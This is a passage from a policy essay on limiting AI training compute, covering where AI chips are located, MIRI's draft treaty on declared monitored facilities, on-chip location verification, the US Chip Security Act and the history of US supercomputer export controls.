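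Gaming cards could also account for a large share of the computing power outside data centers. Nvidia's data-center division has brought in more than 80 percent of the company's revenue since 2024, according to Epoch AI, which leaves less than 20 percent for everything else, including gaming cards. But revenue is a poor measure of computing speed, because data-center buyers also pay for memory and fast networking. If a dollar spent on gaming cards bought four times as many operations per second as a dollar spent on data-center chips, 20 percent of the revenue would supply as much speed as the other 80 percent.

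Comparing the computing capacity inside and outside data centers would require the number of gaming cards, consoles, phones and cars in use, and the speed of each in the same number format. Epoch AI's totals leave out gaming cards and car chips, so they aren't enough for this comparison. Without the missing data, the claim that most of the world's computing capacity is in data centers is a guess.

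Computing capacity doesn't show how much is used, since a phone is idle most of the day and a server usually isn't. Deloitte predicts that giant data centers and company-owned servers will do almost all AI computing in 2026, because the AI circuits in phones and personal computers can handle only simple requests such as summarizing an email. This is a consultancy's forecast, not a measurement, but the reasoning is sensible. Self-driving vehicles are a partial exception because most have chips only slightly less powerful than those in data centers, but Deloitte puts the whole market for AI chips in vehicles, drones and robots at under $5 billion.

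Defenders of a speed limit don't really need to show that most operations are in data centers. A billion phones have a great deal of combined speed, but nobody can easily set them to work on one task. Whether people could gather consumer hardware into a cluster matters more for a limit. Sastry and colleagues see no technical reason why someone couldn't train a model on a dedicated cluster of gaming cards. The cards would perform worse than AI chips, though perhaps not badly enough to deter a determined developer. If each card had a fifth of an H100's speed, 80 of them would match the combined speed of 16 H100s. An authority that relied on lists of data-center chips and their buyers would miss such a cluster.

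### Where the largest training runs happen

Developers of the largest models have little choice about where to train them. Under the assumptions used earlier, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest in 2025, would occupy 65,000 H100s for 90 days. A data center's total power is roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, according to Epoch AI, so this run would need about 90 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers in the world had more than 100 megawatts in 2023.

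A handful of companies also use a large part of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers in December 2025, based on the power capacity that some of them disclosed, financial filings, outside analysts and its own study of large sites:

| Developer | Computing power used (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Main source of the hardware |
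|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running at the time. The rest of the 20 million sold had probably not been installed yet. The figures include research and inference as well as training, so they don't show how large any single training run was. OpenAI, for example, split its computing power about evenly in 2025 between serving users and developing new models.

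The table also supports the argument's point about remote use. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three largest users, own very little of their hardware and already run their work on chips in other companies' buildings.

The dataset compiled by Pilz and colleagues includes only about half of the machines behind the 25 largest known training runs. The others are probably missing because companies keep them secret, since a run of that size couldn't have taken place in an office. Pilz and colleagues also expect that electricity shortages may lead companies to spread a single run over several sites. Each site would probably still be a large data center, but an inspector couldn't judge the size of a run from one building.

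This evidence strongly supports thresholds as high as the one in President Biden's executive order, which applied to clusters of about 50,000 to 100,000 H100s. It is much less relevant to MIRI's training ban, because a developer could break that ban in 90 days with 130 H100s, which would fit into a couple of racks in an ordinary server room.

### How hard each size of site is to find

The table supplements MIRI's scale of difficulty with the power each site would draw and, where one is available, a real cluster of roughly similar size. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per H100, to allow for cooling and other equipment.

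| H100s at the site | Power | MIRI's view of the search | Comparable cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Easy | Colossus, United States (200,000 chips) |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Probably easy | Shakti Cloud, India (8,192) |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Unclear | Jean Zay, France (1,456) |
| Fewer than 100 | Under 140 kilowatts | Quite difficult | A few racks in an office |

The scale is a judgment that MIRI doesn't claim to have tested. The closest thing to a test is Epoch AI's public search for AI data centers. Epoch AI says its researchers find candidate sites through news reports, satellite images and their earlier work, then use more satellite images, building permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's power and computing capacity. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the search covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the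 world's AI computing power.

Those 86 sites must be very large on average. Even if the world's running stock were still 16 million H100-equivalents, as it was in late 2025, 44 percent of it would average about 82,000 per site, and the stock has certainly grown since. So a small private team, using public records and commercial images, has located nearly half of the world's AI computing power at sites close to the top of MIRI's scale, which is good evidence that the largest sites are easy to find. Intelligence agencies with better satellites, and governments with legal powers, should be able to do better.

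Epoch AI's data is less helpful about the other 56 percent because it doesn't show why a site is missing. Epoch AI sets out to cover the world's largest data centers, so a missing site may be small, hard to find or not yet looked for. TechSpot reports that some facilities are so obscure that no news report, rumour or existing database mentions them, and that Epoch AI's capacity estimates, which rely on the size and number of cooling fans, can be off by a factor of two. Sastry and colleagues note that an owner could also hide a facility underground or inside a factory, though they knew of no underground AI supercomputer when they wrote in 2024.

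Satellite images are of little use for finding smaller clusters, which use less power than many ordinary factories. Colossus needs as much power as 250,000 households, according to Pilz and colleagues. At the same rate per chip, 1,000 H100s would use about as much as 1,200 households, and 16 would use as much as 19.

Many medium-sized clusters are public knowledge. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists an upgrade of 1,328 H100s for Italy's Leonardo supercomputer, a Singaporean system with only 320, and Jean Zay. The index's numbers come from the research centers that run these machines and from the European body that funds supercomputers, so an authority could find these clusters by asking. We can't infer from this whether an authority could find a cluster of the same size whose owner wanted to keep it secret.

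### The small remainder

Even supervising 99 percent of the world's AI chips would be almost useless for enforcing a low compute limit, though it would work much better for a high one. The unsupervised 1 percent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000. Divided into groups of 130, these would make about 1,500 clusters, each able to complete in 90 days a training run that MIRI would ban. With a limit at the level of the executive order, the same 200,000 could form at most three clusters above it, each drawing at least 70 megawatts.

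Smuggling shows that a remainder of this size is realistic. Epoch AI cites an estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that more than 100,000 A100 and H100 chips reached China in 2024 despite US export controls. This is a small share of a world stock in the millions, and Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could close the gap between Chinese companies and the American hyperscalers. But even if all the smuggled chips were A100s, which are much slower than H100s, they would be enough for more than a hundred clusters that could each finish a banned run in 90 days.

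MIRI would reply that most chips outside large data centers are harmless because they belong to many owners, few of whom have the skill or the wish to train a forbidden model, and that the draft would have governments monitor sales of chips at or above the H100's speed. It expects that few such chips would be unaccounted for once governments had listed the clusters they knew about. That may be right, but it depends on sales records and owners' intentions, and the share of chips in large data centers is not evidence for it. The computing power outside those centers would also grow with the industry. Epoch AI finds that the world's AI computing power has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022, so a constant 1 percent of it would be more than three times as large a year later.

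The kind of building that holds the other 99 percent also matters. A commercial data center has guards and locked doors, but its operator normally runs it for customers and doesn't let foreign inspectors examine its chips. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies should have legal duties to protect AI models from theft and keep records for regulators, which suggests that they don't think ordinary business practice is enough. Most data centers also run plenty of work unrelated to AI, as Sastry and colleagues point out, so an inspector must still work out which jobs to examine.

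The claim that little would change is therefore fairly accurate about where most of the chips are and how people access them, but not about security and monitoring, which would be new almost everywhere. There are also more sites to guard than the number of data centers suggests, because Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as a single data center if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them.

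## How chips would be moved into monitored facilities and used from there

Inspectors can't check what a chip is doing until someone has found it. MIRI's draft agreement therefore sets rules for AI chips from the factory to their supervised destruction, and requires most of them to be kept in buildings that inspectors can enter. The main alternative is to build the controls into the chip, so that its owner can keep it anywhere. That technology is less mature, although by December 2026 the US Congress was close to requiring a weak version of it for exported chips.

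### One chip from factory to destruction

Under the agreement, monitoring of new AI chips would start during manufacturing. The Coalition Technical Body, which would run the agreement from day to day, would coordinate inspectors at the plants that make the processors and their high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside each processor. The inspectors would also monitor testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

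Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few plants would need to be watched. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors used in AI chips. Most AI chips come from a manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants support, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. They acknowledge that China's emerging domestic supply chain is an exception.

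Inspectors would still have a harder job than those who enforced the 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those inspectors waited at the factory gate and could weigh or x-ray any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. A chip's exterior reveals little about what it can do, so inspectors would need to know its design. Current AI chips do have recognizable features inside, mainly a large amount of high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices.

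The Technical Body must then authorize the sale. It would normally approve buyers in member countries and refuse all others. The Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. That would stop a country from stockpiling chips, leaving the agreement and quickly building a banned system.

Once the chip is in a declared facility, the government enters it in a register, with its location, type, serial number and connections to other chips, and updates the register at least every 90 days. To move the chip, even within the same country, the government must give the Technical Body at least 14 days' notice and wait for its approval, and inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, the chip can be moved first, but the government must report the move as soon as it can.

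A broken chip legally counts as a working one until somebody destroys it under supervision, by an approved method, and the Technical Body receives a certificate. Nobody may salvage or resell its parts without permission. Otherwise an owner could report chips as broken and repair them somewhere else. If the world had 20 million AI chips and 1 percent failed each year, inspectors would have to certify about 550 destructions a day.

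The draft is unclear about whether small owners could buy new chips. Article V lets people keep groups of chips below the 16-chip limit outside declared facilities, and its notes recommend that governments watch for sales above one H100-equivalent, which implies that such sales would continue. But under Article VI, monitors would follow every new AI chip until it is installed in a declared cluster. Read literally, this rule would prevent a university department from buying eight new chips for its own server room, although it could keep eight old ones there.

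### Moving the clusters that already exist

Existing chips need a separate procedure because nobody tracked them from the factory. Article V gives each country 120 days to find every covered cluster, list its chips and bring them into declared facilities. Owners may not split a cluster into smaller groups to avoid the rule, so a company with 24 H100s couldn't exempt itself by moving 12 to another office.

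An appendix to the draft sets out a slower timetable that starts with the largest sites. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the last column below shows how long the smallest cluster in each group would take to reach that limit, using MIRI's usual assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for monitoring | Time for the smallest cluster to reach the ban |
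|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each deadline falls at about the time the smallest cluster in the group could finish a banned run started on the first day. Larger clusters in the same group could finish much sooner. One with 9,000 H100s would need only 1.3 days, finishing more than a week before its deadline. Giving the biggest clusters the earliest deadlines still makes sense, since they are the most urgent to control and the easiest to find.

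The final stage conflicts with Article V, because a country that took two years to find its smallest clusters would miss the 120-day deadline. In the appendix, owners are expected to have reported all covered clusters by day 100, so the remaining time is mostly for finding unreported ones. Scher and colleagues also mention a different schedule, with 10 days for sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 for those above 10,000. They concede that any staged approach gives governments more opportunity to hide chips.

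On the first day, officials would go to the major data centers to stop anyone from removing chips. Over the following days, they would review several years of sales records from chip makers, server companies and distributors, and interview people who build and maintain data centers. Inspectors would also visit sites that use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check whether any had become data centers. To find the smallest clusters, the authorities would depend more on undercover operations, monitoring of the black market and payments to owners who come forward.

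The appendix projects that authorities would register most chips quickly but take much longer to find most clusters. This seems likely, given how concentrated ownership is. However, the projection extends a curve fitted to a dataset by Pilz and colleagues, which leaves out recent clusters with fewer than about 2,000 H100s. The projection is therefore weak evidence about how many small clusters exist.

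Scher and colleagues expect that officials could locate large data centers in days or weeks, but that moving chips might have to wait for new data-center space. If clusters below 1,000 chips held just 1 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, rehousing those chips would require about 280 megawatts of data-center capacity within months, roughly the capacity of xAI's Colossus when it had 200,000 chips. MIRI wants governments to prepare the space before the agreement begins.

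### What owners would keep and what would change

Companies and individuals would still own their chips. A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could normally stay where it is if the owner could install the required monitoring and security equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move to a manageable number of larger sites, and their owners would use them over a network. The draft doesn't say clearly what would happen to clusters between those sizes.

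A declared site would have to be accessible, and the draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours of leaving an airport with scheduled international flights. If a country spread its chips over too many buildings to monitor, the Technical Body could order it to use fewer buildings.

The draft also asks countries to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers, because mixing them makes it harder to tell what the AI chips are doing. This is a preference, and Scher and colleagues say separating the two could be more inconvenient than monitoring a mixed site. Data centers commonly mix them today.

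Continuous monitoring would be a much bigger change. Inspectors could be on site, install cameras that reveal tampering, and measure electricity use, heat and network traffic. The operator would have to declare what jobs the chips were running, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check the declarations. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors verify that they stayed off.

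The Technical Body could also restrict what the machines can do. Training with 2025 methods requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so slow network cables can make a cluster poorly suited to training models while still letting it run them. The Technical Body could also limit which number formats the chips can use. An H100 confined to 64-bit arithmetic would take about 30 times as long to train a model as one working at 8 bits, while a physical simulation that already needed 64 bits would run as fast as before.

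Some industries already operate under continuous inspection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate unless a government inspector is present. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. These examples show that continuous inspection is practical, but data centers would be harder to inspect than nuclear sites, where the material stays the same from one day to the next. A data center can switch from a permitted job to a forbidden one by loading different software.

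Putting the chips together also makes them easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. The notes to MIRI's earlier treaty draft, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, also mention destroying them. An owner who moves chips into a declared facility therefore accepts some risk that they will be disabled or destroyed in a dispute between governments.

### What a secure building would need

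A secure facility has to keep outsiders from stealing chips or AI models and keep its own operator from cheating. MIRI's draft is mostly about the operator. It calls for equipment that reveals tampering and for physical barriers against removing chips, but it doesn't set a detailed standard for resisting spies or hackers.

RAND, an American research organization, offers such a standard in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A model's weights are its parameters, so anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that a site should probably be able to stop:

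| Security level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

At the higher levels, security affects the staff and the daily work as much as the building. The operator keeps few copies of the weights, stores them on closely monitored systems and gives few people access to them. It runs a program to detect disloyal or compromised employees, limits how fast data can leave the site, and pays specialists to attack its defenses. RAND judged that no developer could yet reach the fifth level and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

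Most declared facilities might not need nearly that much security. There is no point in guarding the weights of a model that anyone can download. A single international laboratory like the one the MAGIC proposal describes would be very different, because it would hold the most advanced models in the world and every major intelligence service would have a reason to attack it.

International inspection makes this kind of security harder, because RAND recommends reducing the number of people with access, while MIRI would add inspectors from a rival country. The draft would limit the risk by requiring logs of access to training data and forbidding inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training facility. Military and intelligence sites could rely more on automatic monitoring and admit foreign inspectors less often. Scher and colleagues recognize that other countries might see this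 as unfair. It would also mean fewer inspections at some of the places where a government could most easily hide a project.

The United States already imposes security conditions on some foreign data centers. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security opened its validated-end-user scheme to them, which lets an approved operator receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. To qualify, an operator has to describe its physical and network security and its customers, keep records, and accept visits by US officials. The scheme shows that some private operators will accept inspection in return for chips. It is weaker evidence that MIRI's plan would work, because operators apply voluntarily and the United States doesn't have to open its own data centers to anyone.

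### Getting access from outside

Someone also has to check who is using the chips, because guards and locked doors can't stop a customer from logging in from another country. The company that runs the chips is in the best position to do this.

Banks are legally required to identify their customers, a rule known as "know your customer". Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar rule for cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The government would set a computing-power threshold, and cloud companies would verify the identities only of customers above it, keep records on them and report high-risk cases to the authorities.

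Heim and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They want providers to protect AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and, where necessary, act against those who break the rules. A provider could cut off a customer's access far more quickly than a court could seize a building full of chips.

Under MIRI's agreement, a biology laboratory with 24 H100s, for example, would move them to a declared facility, where the operator would confirm the laboratory's identity and issue accounts to its staff. The staff could run existing models or simulate proteins, though the operator would have to declare those jobs to the inspectors. Training their own model on the 24 chips would reach the 10²² FLOP monitoring threshold in about five days. A longer run would need approval beforehand, and the laboratory would have to show inspectors its code and data.

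This is more intrusive than an ordinary cloud contract. The billing records and technical data that providers already hold don't expose a customer's code, but rerunning a job to check a declaration requires the program and its inputs. A hospital or a company with trade secrets would have good reason to object to sharing these, even with only a few inspectors.

Identity checks may not reveal that a customer is dividing its work among several providers or renting through another company, so providers would need to find out who ultimately controls an account and share some information with one another or with a regulator. A properly identified customer could also lie about the purpose of a job.

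Remote customers are already a problem for US export policy. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centers instead of buying them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A US Commerce Department rule issued in November 2026 began restricting their access to clusters that could train advanced models. A bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would explicitly authorize the department to regulate such rentals. MIRI's draft would let countries outside the agreement rent chips from members under monitoring, though its notes also allow for a ban on this.

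### Putting the controls on the chip

If a chip could reliably report its location and block forbidden work, there would be much less reason to move it. The biology laboratory could keep its 24 H100s in its own building. Scher and colleagues say that centralization might not be strictly necessary if there were other ways to monitor chips. Aguirre's plan already depends on controls built into chips, since large clusters would need approval from his remote governor to continue computing, wherever they were.

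Location verification is the simplest of these controls. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which answers with a digital signature that only that chip should be able to produce. The server measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

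The method can usually identify the country a chip is in, but not the building. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An authority could probably notice that a chip sold to Malaysia had gone to China, but could not tell whether somebody had moved it across town to join an illegal cluster.

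An expiring licence would give the authority more control. The chip would work for a fixed period or a fixed amount of computation, then stop or slow down unless it received a new signed permission. A smuggled chip would become useless even if nobody found it. Scher and colleagues suggest that each renewal could require approval from several governments, so a country that left the agreement would soon lose the use of its chips. This would also give those governments considerable power over every legitimate user.

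Designers could also make chips that exchange data at full speed with a small, fixed group of other chips and only slowly with the rest. Owners could then combine a few chips for ordinary work but would struggle to build a large training cluster. This would limit cluster size more directly than location tracking does, though it would work less well if developers learned to train effectively over slow connections.

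All of these controls are hard to secure because the owner has physical possession of the chip and plenty of time to look for a flaw, and a method that defeats the control on one chip may work on thousands. Current chips could receive location tracking through an update to their firmware, the basic software that operates the hardware, but an owner could decline to install it. MIRI suggests including the tracking in important security updates. It expects this to help against individuals but doesn't think it would stop a determined government.

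*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, gives the usual estimate of how long better controls would take to develop. It considers a situation in which capable governments might secretly try to defeat the controls but would face serious consequences if caught. According to Scher and colleagues, it estimates that ideal solutions for that situation would take two to five years to develop, and that less secure but potentially workable ones would be available in months. In 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress since the estimate and thought the ideal solutions were still two to five years away.

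Once the controls have been developed, they have to be added to the chips that people use. Aarne and colleagues thought it might take four years to produce enough new chips with the controls. MIRI hopes that technicians could modify existing chips in one or two years if the authorities already knew where the chips were. If this work starts only after development ends, the whole process would take three to seven years with modified chips and six to nine with new ones.

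On-chip control therefore can't yet replace MIRI's facilities. The choice between them depends on how soon somebody could build a dangerous system. If governments have a decade, they could develop secure chips first and spare many small owners from having to move their chips. MIRI thinks they may not have that long, so it would move the chips now and loosen the arrangement when on-chip control is ready. Moving the chips first would also make it faster to modify them later, because their locations would be known.

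### The Chip Security Act

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to track chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress that May, grew out of this plan but concentrates on tracking. It is meant to stop companies from buying advanced AI chips legally and then diverting them to China.

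The bill lets the government accept several kinds of proof. One House Rules Committee draft lists periodic inspections at the customer's site, certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, and location checks by network signal. Another House Rules Committee version (2025) would have required location verification before export within a year of the law's enactment, using technology feasible on the day it was enacted. Supporters also present tracking as a way to sell more chips. According to the Senate text from US Congress, tracking could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to foreign partners.

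A House committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Senate then included it in its version of the annual defense bill. In November the Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported.

According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, a bill in Congress would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. By early December, the last congressional leader whose consent the bill needed had agreed to include it in the final defense package. It was not yet law, but Congress has passed the annual defense bill every year for half a century.

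The chip industry's main objection was that the technology might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical discussions that chip tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an MIT Technology Review interview. Foster said the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

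Public evidence suggests that software can verify a chip's location. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that such verification is "technically feasible to develop" and says working prototypes exist on H100s. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for confirming the identity and location of chips for government audits. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-center chips.

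A company can't easily argue that tracking is infeasible while requiring its customers to use it. The more reasonable objection is that nobody has tested the technology worldwide, and trade associations wanted that testing before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the industry can't oppose deployment and also demand evidence from a global deployment. Still, 100,000 chips is only about half a percent of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's customers had little reason to attack a tool they had chosen to install. The bill's inspection option helps because a company could comply even if tracking by network signal proved unreliable.

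Nvidia has also objected on security grounds. In August 2025 its security chief, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that chips should have no kill switches or back doors, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. This is a serious argument against remote shutdown, because a flaw in a control present on millions of chips could let an attacker disable hospitals, banks and laboratories at once.

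The Act would require much less than that. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the draft bill excludes consumer hardware, does not mandate kill switches, and prohibits features that weaken cybersecurity. It also postpones more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. Reber's argument applies better to Foster's original plan, and better still to MIRI's draft, which lists remote deactivation among the methods the Technical Body could use.

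Nvidia's own requirement is not a substitute for a law. The company gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties. The requirement also does not cover customers in the United States or chips from other manufacturers.

Even if the Act passes, it would provide only a small part of what a speed limit needs. It covers chips that leave the United States and doesn't limit the size of the models their owners train on them. But it would make manufacturers and customers track where chips are after the sale. Without those records, anyone carrying out MIRI's 120-day search would have to reconstruct the chips' locations from old invoices.

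## What happened to the speed limits on supercomputers, 1980s to 2006

Tracking exported chips would be a new way to carry out an old policy. From the 1980s the United States required licences to export computers above a set speed, and it let some countries have the fastest machines only at a named site, with guards and a record of who used them. These controls are the longest trial of any speed threshold. Officials raised the threshold seven times between 1993 and 2002, nearly a thousandfold in total, and in 2006 they abandoned the unit they had measured it in.

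The U.S. government feared that fast computers would help rivals design nuclear weapons or hunt submarines. Western countries coordinated their limits through CoCom, a committee founded in 1949 to keep technology from the Soviet bloc. In 1984 the United States also agreed on common rules with Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers. There were few machines to watch, with 109 American-made supercomputers in the world, excluding the Defense Department's, and only 44 of them abroad, according to declassified papers in the U.S. Department of State's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985).

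### The measure

By the 1990s the rules measured speed as Composite Theoretical Performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The calculation took the peak rate at which each processor could do arithmetic, multiplied it by a factor for the length of the numbers, and combined the results for all the processors in the machine. The factor was:

1/3 + (bit length ÷ 96)

In MTOPS ratings, an operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full, and one on 32-bit numbers counted as two-thirds. A processor that could do 300 million 32-bit operations per second was therefore rated at 200 MTOPS. TPP, the measure in today's chip rules, gives shorter numbers less weight, counting a 32-bit operation as half a 64-bit one. Both measure theoretical peak performance.

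### Permission for one machine at one address

For the fastest machines, the buyer had to sign a Security Safeguard Plan before the exporter could get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)* covers only one user, one address, one machine and one purpose. In the sample, an imaginary company in Atlantis wants a 16-processor server for underwater weather forecasting.

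The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* sets out standard conditions much like those for MIRI's declared facilities. The computer stays in a secure building with round-the-clock monitoring. Security staff approve each user, inspect programs where necessary, remove any that break the terms of the licence, and keep usage logs for at least two years. American officials can visit on short notice to read the logs and examine the software. The owner needs permission to move the computer, make it faster or let anyone run programs on it remotely. If the Bureau allowed remote use, it could require each remote site with full access to sign its own addendum.

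The Bureau asked most commercial buyers only to certify how they would use the computer. Officials disagreed about whether the full conditions worked on a machine with many users. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* describes a dispute over sales to Israeli universities, in which one official argued that safeguards were impossible with such wide access. The Energy Department eventually voted for a large shared Cray and against several smaller machines, reasoning that scientists who wanted to work on a bomb would be less likely to get caught on a small computer in their own building. If the department was right, speed is a poor way to decide which machines to monitor.

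### The Cray in New Delhi

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. A fast enough machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Slower ones took more than 150 hours, so over six of the ten days had passed before the forecast was ready. Negotiations with the United States stalled for a year over safeguards. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, American negotiators were widely believed to have dropped their demands in December 1986 that Americans operate the computer and be free to make surprise inspections. India regarded both demands as infringements of its sovereignty.

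The United States and India signed an agreement in October 1987. India had asked for Cray's two-processor XMP-24 but had to accept the single-processor XMP-14, in a $20 million deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the computer went to the national weather forecasting centre in New Delhi and remained under direct US security there until 1994.

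The restrictions had some effect. In 1992 the *Times of India* complained that aeronautical engineers could not use the Cray for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021) reprints a 1993 article by the American journalist Stuart Auerbach that describes the episode. Cray officials cited it as evidence that the safeguards worked. It is evidence that the site would refuse people who openly asked to do forbidden work, but catching someone who disguises a missile calculation as meteorology is harder.

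In a second sale, Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but the first Bush administration spent two years arguing about safeguards, and India withdrew in December 1992. By then the technology was 11 years old, and Cray could not find another buyer.

India had meanwhile spent the same amount developing its own supercomputer, the Param, by linking as many as 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reported that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy, though that probably compares peak speeds, which overstate the performance of linked machines. The Param was priced at $350,000, and its 14 buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia.

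Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group opposed to nuclear proliferation, said the Param vindicated the policy because India had been forced to build its own machine. Cray's director of international trade said the US government had created a competitor. They could both be right, since the dispute denied India a particular computer for several years, but by the end India had machines that it could use in its nuclear program, or sell to anyone, with no American conditions.

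### Raising the line

Even before this, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called static thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them. The government chose to review the threshold from time to time instead.

In 1996 it also sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 could buy computers of any speed without a licence, while sales to Tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea were almost impossible. The main arguments were about Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The table gives the speed above which a sale to Tier 3 countries needed a licence. Most of the figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress.

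| Date of rule or announcement | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1993–94 | 1,500 to 2,000 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

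(The second row is a range because the United States moved to 2,000 under its agreement with Japan, while Japan protested and went only to 1,500. McLoughlin and Fergusson give 1,500 as the general US figure for 1994.)

Raising the threshold from 195 to 190,000 is about the same as doubling it every year for ten years. In principle, though, the threshold was supposed to depend on danger as well as on the market. Seymour Goodman and Peter Wolcott led two studies for the government. The second, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, lists three conditions under which such a control makes sense. Some important military problems must be impossible to solve well without a fast computer, some hostile countries must be capable of working on those problems, and fast computers must have features that let a government control them. A sensible threshold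 must therefore be above the speed of machines that anybody can get and below the speed that the important problems require.

In 1996 the government thought it had found such a range. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) predicted that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available within two years, and said that a significant number of strategic applications began at 10,000. The rule set the civilian limit at 7,000 and deleted the word "supercomputer" from the regulations.

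Four years later the line was at 28,000 MTOPS, well inside the range that the government itself had called strategic. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, cites a 2001 Energy Department finding that 10,000-MTOPS computers would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. In January 2002 the line went up to 190,000. By the Defense Department's figures, computers at that level could meet 98 percent of its own military needs. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the number on the market and what they thought they could control, not on what people could do with the machines.

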